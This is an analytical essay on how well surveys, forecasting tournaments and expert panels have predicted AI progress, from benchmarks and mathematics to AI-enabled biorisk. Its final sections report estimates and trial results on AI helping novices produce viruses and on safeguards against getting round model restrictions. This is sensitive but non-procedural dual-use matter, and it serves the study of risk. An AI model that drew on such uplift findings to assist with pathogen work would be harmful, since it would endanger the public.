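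The published years also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst must fit a curve to each person's answers and choose how to merge the curves. If half of a group is certain that a milestone is 10 years away and the other half is certain that it is 100 years away, the average forecast rises to 50% in year 10 and stays there until year 100. No single "50% year" would represent the whole group.

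Critics have focused on who responds. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that, with a response rate of 15%, researchers who do not worry about AI may have ignored the invitation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show what non-respondents believed.

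### Which milestones AI has reached

Nobody can check a forecast of 2047 yet, but the surveys also covered narrower tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 32 tasks in the 2016 round. For five of these, the table gives the year by which the combined forecast put a 50% chance on AI being able to do the task.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
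| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | about 2026 | Chatbots could by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck better than a human driver | about 2027 | Driverless trucks began a limited commercial service in Texas in 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems in 2025, when the best student had scored 90 |

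Researchers' predictions were about right for poker, too optimistic for laundry and 25 years too pessimistic for the Putnam math competition. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, trucks that drive themselves along a few highways may not meet the truck-driving milestone, since they don't do everything a truck driver does.

Listing only the milestones that AI has already reached makes researchers look too pessimistic, even if their errors are evenly split between too early and too late. A forecast of 2050 can already have proved too late, but nobody can show before 2050 that it was too early. Milestones with forecast dates before about 2026 are a fairer test because errors in both directions have had time to appear.

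### Go

In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional Go player, Norimoto Yoda, after starting with a four-stone advantage. Its creator, Rémi Coulom, guessed that a program might beat a top player on equal terms in ten years. In a book that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also suggested about a decade, because programs had been improving by roughly one rank a year. But DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

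The estimates were a reasonable extrapolation for the programs of 2014, which chose moves by playing out large numbers of partly random games. AlphaGo combined that kind of search with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. An early sign of this progress came in December 2014, when Chris Maddison and colleagues reported that a neural network that did no searching had won 97% of its games against GNU Go, a conventional program. An expert who kept to the ten-year estimate after that was underrating this result.

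Lee had much better evidence and was still wrong. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's five official games against Fan Hui, and Lee said before his own match that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. Professionals who studied the October games thought AlphaGo was weaker than Lee, and they were probably right about the version that played them. But DeepMind spent the next five months improving the program, and Lee had not allowed enough for how fast it was improving.

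A few months later, in their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. The forecast gave a 50% chance within about 18 years. Although they set this harder test after AlphaGo's match with Lee, it required an ability AlphaGo had not shown, which was learning from little practice.

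### Open problems in mathematics

The error in mathematics was larger. In December 2024 AI Impacts ran another round of its survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, the same month OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven.

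The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution showed that the equations can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. The solution came after 21 months, whereas the survey's respondents had expected to wait about thirty years.

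AI had several early successes. One alone would have been weak evidence against the forecast, since a median of 2054 leaves half of the probability for earlier years. In late November, Brune and van Erven's *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, and Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture among the long-standing problems resolved with substantial help from AI. Respondents in 2016 had expected AI to routinely find and prove publishable theorems in around 2060, but in October, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models could produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

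Other experts were less pessimistic than the survey's median, but they disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which gives his forecast a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

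Todd attributes part of his error to having expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems whose answers are known and having new insights. Expectations about this gap affected how people could interpret results at the time, as well as the dates they predicted. In July 2024, five months before the survey, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point short of a gold medal. Nobody knew how wide the gap was, and people who expected a narrow one could take the score as early evidence about research, while those who expected a wide one could take it as a success at school competitions.

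### When a wrong date leads to a wrong reading

Someone can predict that a result is very far off and still recognise its importance when it arrives. In October 2026, two days after OpenAI released solutions to many open problems, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction" and now expected mathematical research to change massively. People who were unimpressed may have been less likely to write in, but Santens at least did not use his old expectations as a reason to doubt the new proof. However, he was judging what the proof meant for mathematics, which is easier for a mathematician than judging what it means for the risk of serious harm.

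Whether a surprise changes an expert's view depends on the possibilities they allowed for beforehand. In a made-up example, two experts in 2024 consider the same two theories of progress. If progress is slow, AI has a 3% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and if it is fast, the chance is 40%. The first expert gives the fast theory a 20% chance of being right and the second gives it 1%. When a solution arrives, the first expert's confidence in the fast theory should become

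(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.03) = 77%.

The same calculation gives only 12% for the second expert. Both experts had thought a solution by 2026 unlikely, at about 10% and 3%, and a survey asking for a median year might have recorded similar dates for them. But the first should now expect further rapid progress, while the second will probably call the solution a fluke.

The second expert is consistent, but would need several more surprises to reach the same view. An official who asks such an expert about each new result will keep hearing that it changes little. The expert's next forecasts will probably also put milestones too late, because they come from the same theory.

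Experts can also dismiss a warning sign they chose themselves. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many other computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. Now that AI has solved one, he complains of a "shell game" in which people deny ever having doubted that it could and choose another feat that would change their minds. Aaronson is relying on memory, and some of those colleagues may have good reasons to think mathematical ability is less dangerous than they once assumed. If they had written down in 2006 why a solved problem would worry them, it would be easier to tell whether they had learned something or just changed their standard.

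## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI progress

Forecasting tournaments create the kind of written record that Aaronson's colleagues never made. Participants give probabilities for precisely worded events, and the organisers score these forecasts once they know the outcomes. Most of the questions scored so far are about how fast AI improves, as were the older milestone predictions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did most to establish the method. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" meant if that was possible. He spent two decades collecting forecasts from such people and found that most did no better than crude rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. But a few forecasters did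 far better than the rest in a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, define superforecasters mainly as people who finished in the top 2% in one of those years. They stayed accurate in later years, but on geopolitical questions, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cautions that the skill does not necessarily carry over to other subjects. It is also no longer clear that humans forecast better than AI, since the professionals' lead over AI forecasters in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, was too small to be statistically significant.

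### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts on AI, pandemics and other possible causes of catastrophe. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters had distinctive views on long-term risks.

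*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes the main stages of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and domain experts then debated in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups and asked everyone to forecast again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

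By September 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened in four tests of AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
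| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The same advances in language models raised all four results, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would have made the actual outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

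An earlier contest produced a similar ranking. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores, and the actual score on MATH was far into the upper tail of the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The best-calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

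The 2022 tournament's climate questions suggest that AI specialists may have forecast AI progress more accurately because domain experts expect faster technological progress than superforecasters do, rather than because they understand AI better. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

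The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. This may be because optimists are more likely to enter a field, which would produce both results even if the experts had no special insight into AI. The early dates that AGI specialists gave in polls may have the same cause.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

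Individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, which are to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules therefore did well partly because of the mix of questions. Someone who predicted no change would have done well on most questions but been completely wrong about the mathematical olympiad, which is the sort of result that officials most need help with.

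Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. A median helps because forecasts that are too high offset forecasts that are too low. It can do little about errors that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as happened with the AI forecasts.

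The organisers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about long-term risk to trust. The correlations between accuracy and participants' estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. These correlations are weaker evidence against a relationship than they seem, because with only 38 questions and small differences in skill, luck strongly affects who ranks as accurate, which would hide a real relationship. Still, an official can't currently settle a dispute about catastrophic risk by checking which side better predicted benchmark scores. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

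### The panel that began in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute started a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025. It surveys the same people about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists of the kind policymakers would be likely to consult, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Unlike most surveys of AI researchers, the panel has fixed rules for settling each question and pays people partly according to their accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

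Experts disagreed a great deal. In the first three waves, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. Two officials who each consulted a different expert could have heard very different forecasts.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, allows the clearest comparison of forecasts with results. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most, but his forecasts of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030 were also much too slow.

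Experts also underestimated progress on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than forecast.

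According to a footnote in the same article, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 test problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to the set that some AI could already solve. The forecast was still too low, but the jump from one problem to five exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved.

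In spring 2026, an AI model nearly reached the level that experts and superforecasters were predicting for the end of the year while their forecasting survey was still open. The survey asked about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, in terms of how long a human expert would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the record at the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

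The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected an 8-hour horizon by 2028, two years before the median expert. Superforecasters were behind the experts in 2022, but that may have reflected what they knew about AI at the time more than any lasting weakness.

The spring survey also repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% changed their answer by no more than one point, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

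People who changed their estimates by no more than a point were not necessarily being stubborn, because one point on the scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Those who already expected a great deal from AI also had little reason to update, and a faster rise in test scores is only indirect evidence about society in 2040. But it is odd that one person in nine lowered their estimate by more than a point while AI kept beating the panel's forecasts.

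Precise wording makes these questions possible to score, but the scored question sometimes differs from the one people wanted answered. For example, the panel counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. The median expert expects this in 2050, if it happens before 2100. The rule ensures that the question will have an answer, but each respondent has to predict both what AI will do and how readily the other panellists will acknowledge it.

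Experts also forecast when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had expected governments to intervene within weeks would therefore have received no credit, despite understanding the situation well.

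The June and July 2026 wave covered benefits, such as falls in deaths from disease by 2050, so much of it cannot be scored for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. No accuracy report for the whole panel seems to have appeared by early December. Comparisons with events so far cover a handful of questions, some of which drew attention because the forecasts had failed.

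### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Todd compared how well several groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have predicted progress well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

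Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in the result. The comparison also covers a single period of rapid progress, which makes people who always expect rapid progress look good, just as the extremist in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues looked good in extreme cases.

A survey by the website AI Digest provides a more systematic test. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

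| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
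| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench. Some participants had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would bring scrutiny, so part of that error may have been about what companies would report. Most participants feared AI but did not consistently overestimate its progress. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy gave little indication of whose long-term view was right.

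The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made a bolder forecast in April 2025. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

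Any single figure for the pace depends on the method of calculation. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories of prediction, but averaging across individual predictions would have given 75% even in February. The time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. No one can calculate a Brier score for *AI 2027*, because it describes the single story its creators considered most likely and does not give a probability for each event.

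The assessment changed again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put the acceleration of AI research five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had listed this acceleration among the things behind schedule. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had previously given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole team now expects it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

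That is a large revision in response to one uncertain estimate about one company. It may be correct, since the group had explained in advance why such an acceleration would matter. But anyone who dismissed *AI 2027* in February because it was running at 65% would have had to reconsider nine months later.

In August, METR (2025) reported a study in which experts and superforecasters judged in advance which AI results would be informative. Even assuming AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the median expert put the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 18%. Both groups agreed that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

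### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes his errors partly to misunderstanding how benchmark scores rise. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Steady improvement along such a curve multiplies the odds of success, score / (1 − score), by the same factor each period.

Suppose the odds on an invented benchmark triple every six months. Starting from 2%, the scores over three years would be roughly

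2%, 6%, 16%, 36%, 62%, 83%, 94%.

Someone who saw only the rise from 2% to 6% and extended it in a straight line would expect a score of about 25% after three years. The true score would be 94%, even though progress had never accelerated. Todd says that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. So a small gain at the bottom of a scale can be important early evidence, but it is easy to ignore because the model still fails nearly every question.

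Forecasters who know about the curve can still forecast badly. Some participants in the AI Digest survey argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon be near the maximum. Their forecasts were too high, and Epoch AI found no convincing explanation for why scores stopped near 80%.

Todd's other error was to expect progress to slow. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the newer one, but progress stayed on the newer one.

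The panel's answers on time horizons contain a much stronger version of the same assumption. To go from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, so from 2027 each doubling would take roughly two and a half to three years. These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps no individual believed exactly this, but the group seems to have expected a sharp slowdown almost immediately.

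Expecting a return to normal is usually sensible. It would have improved forecasts about climate technology, where forecasters predicted a rapid take-off that never came. But a few months of surprising AI results may be consistent with either a lucky streak or a faster trend.

Extrapolation still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the trend. The best FrontierMath score was 2% at the end of 2024, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3, and 40.7% a year later. If the starting point is 2%, the odds of a correct answer rose 34-fold that year, and another such rise would take the score to 96% by the end of 2026. If it is 24%, the odds only about doubled, and repeating that would take the score to 60%. A careful forecaster in January 2026 could have defended either trend, though the 94% that AI had reached by September supports the steeper one.

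### From test scores to consequences

Forecasters have been less accurate, and have had less evidence to use, when predicting the effects of these improvements. Nearly everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

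AI has not had large effects on economic output or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. This is compatible with the $100 billion figure, which is only about 0.3% of the US economy. Someone who inferred from FrontierMath that AI was about to transform the labour market would have been wrong so far, despite being right about the mathematics.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same division in Kokotajlo's forecasts. *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and later work as agents, and it was about right on the amount of computation in the largest training run of 2024. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that would change people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds. The propaganda was milder than Kokotajlo had feared, he now thinks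 he was probably wrong about persuasion, and the split did not happen. In *AI 2027*, he and his colleagues predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but it has not.

Nardo's explanation is that capabilities follow regular trends that a forecaster can extend, while politics and culture do not. Someone known for accurately predicting benchmark scores may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting how people will use an AI system or respond to it. The evidence is thin, however, because Nardo relies mostly on two scenarios written by overlapping groups of people, and it is debatable which of their predictions should count.

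The AI Digest survey included a few questions closer to risk, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its official danger rating for its models in three areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI judged that all three ratings rose, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to establish how good the forecasters were. OpenAI also sets the ratings itself, so the participants were predicting a company's decision as well as a danger.

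## Expert estimates of how much a given result changes a risk

Few studies have asked experts directly how much a particular AI result would change the probability of a serious harm. The most detailed evidence comes from biology, where researchers collected risk estimates, a laboratory trial tested an assumption behind them, and forecasters could then revise their estimates.

### The virology milestone

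For the study behind the virology figures, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that a test in early 2026 had shown AI to have a particular capability. The generalists gave similar answers to the experts, whose medians included these:

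| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block attempts to get around safeguards and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The survey forecast that AI would match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. By then, AI could probably also perform strongly on long questions about creating biological threats, another of the thirteen capabilities.

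*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers discovered this by measuring how well human teams did on the test, which they decided to do after seeing how much importance the experts attached to the milestone in their forecasts. o3 was already known to be good at virology questions. An essay by one of the novice trial's designers, published by METR (2026), notes that it had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. But nobody knew whether AI matched a top team until five teams had taken the test.

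An important result can therefore go unnoticed because nobody has made the comparison needed to reveal it. An official waiting for news that AI had matched a top team would have heard nothing in April 2025, even though the model was already on sale. The experts had correctly identified a result they would want to know about, but assumed they had at least five years to prepare for it.

The fivefold increase in risk is harder to interpret because it comes from a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. If AI matches a top virology team by early 2026, it is probably also improving quickly at many other things. Some of the extra risk may come from those other improvements, so 1.5% is not an estimate of the effect of the virology skill alone.

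The experts also associated slightly more risk with a high test score than with half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus. The two figures are medians from separate questions, and the small difference may be noise. Even so, one would expect the ability to make the virus to worry experts far more, because it is much closer to an actual attack. The experts may have assumed that an AI with such a high score could also guide beginners through the work.

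*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a different method and similarly estimated that a dangerous AI capability would raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for that report too, and the field is small enough for many of its members to have heard the same arguments.

### What forecasters expected of the novice trial

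Hong and colleagues ran a trial to test whether AI could guide novices through laboratory work. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete the three core tasks with AI, and what share would do so with only the internet. The last column shows the AI figure divided by the internet figure.

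| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, but mainly because they overestimated the novices. They expected nearly a third to succeed without any AI, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas superforecasters expected it to double. Someone who concluded from the headline figures that virologists were the most gullible about AI would have misread their mistake. (These are ratios of group medians, and individual virologists may have expected larger or smaller effects.)

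Chance could explain the differences between the groups. If virologists had the same views as everyone else, a gap as large as the AI group's would appear in about one sample in fifteen. The gap between superforecasters and the two groups of experts was even weaker evidence of a real difference. Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their data. In more than three-quarters of these, the superforecasters had the lowest forecasts, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. This makes the order fairly likely to be real, but choosing advisers on the strength of one trial would be rash.

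### What the trial could and could not detect

The panel clearly overestimated how many novices would finish. A 27% success rate in the AI group would have meant about 21 people, but only four succeeded. It is less clear that the panel overestimated how much AI helps, because so few people finished in either group.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. At the success rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The panel's median forecasts, 12% and 27%, imply that AI would multiply the odds by

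(0.27 / 0.73) / (0.12 / 0.88) = 2.7.

Even if AI had raised the success rate by as much as the panel predicted in relative terms, the trial would have had more than a one in four chance of missing the effect. The plausible range for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the panel's forecast of 2.25. When the researchers combined data from all the tasks, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The forecast is close to the top of that range, so it was probably too high, but the trial does not rule it out.

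The results for individual tasks, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises, are more favourable to AI than the main result:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |

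The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the researchers compared several outcomes in more than one way, and with enough comparisons, at least one will usually look significant.

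The novices were poor judges of how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Novices who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this comparison.

Results were very different when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The study was smaller than the laboratory trial,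 and participants knew it was about AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Both experiments used AI models from around mid-2025, so a specialist who had seen only one of them could have misjudged how much those models helped novices. The models also often did better alone than the novices using them. This suggests that novices struggled partly to get good answers out of a model and to recognise them, which they may learn to do better.

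### How the estimates of risk changed

Parry and colleagues first surveyed their panel some time after August 2025, months after o3 matched the virologists. A member of the earlier panel who stood by their answers should by then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. But the new panel's median for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's estimate before the milestone, even though the new question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

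Several explanations are possible. The two panels had a different mix of members, and those on the second may never have thought the virology test important. Some may have been counting on safeguards, which the earlier panel expected to cancel most of the added risk. Or people may find a milestone less alarming once it has passed without an epidemic than when they imagined it. Asking the earlier panel again would help separate these explanations. Until that happens, a conditional forecast is weak evidence of what experts will say when the condition comes true.

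The median also doesn't show how widely the second panel disagreed. A quarter of its members put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The drop in the median after the trial, from 0.3% to 0.2%, is small by comparison. The estimate from the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately started lower and also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

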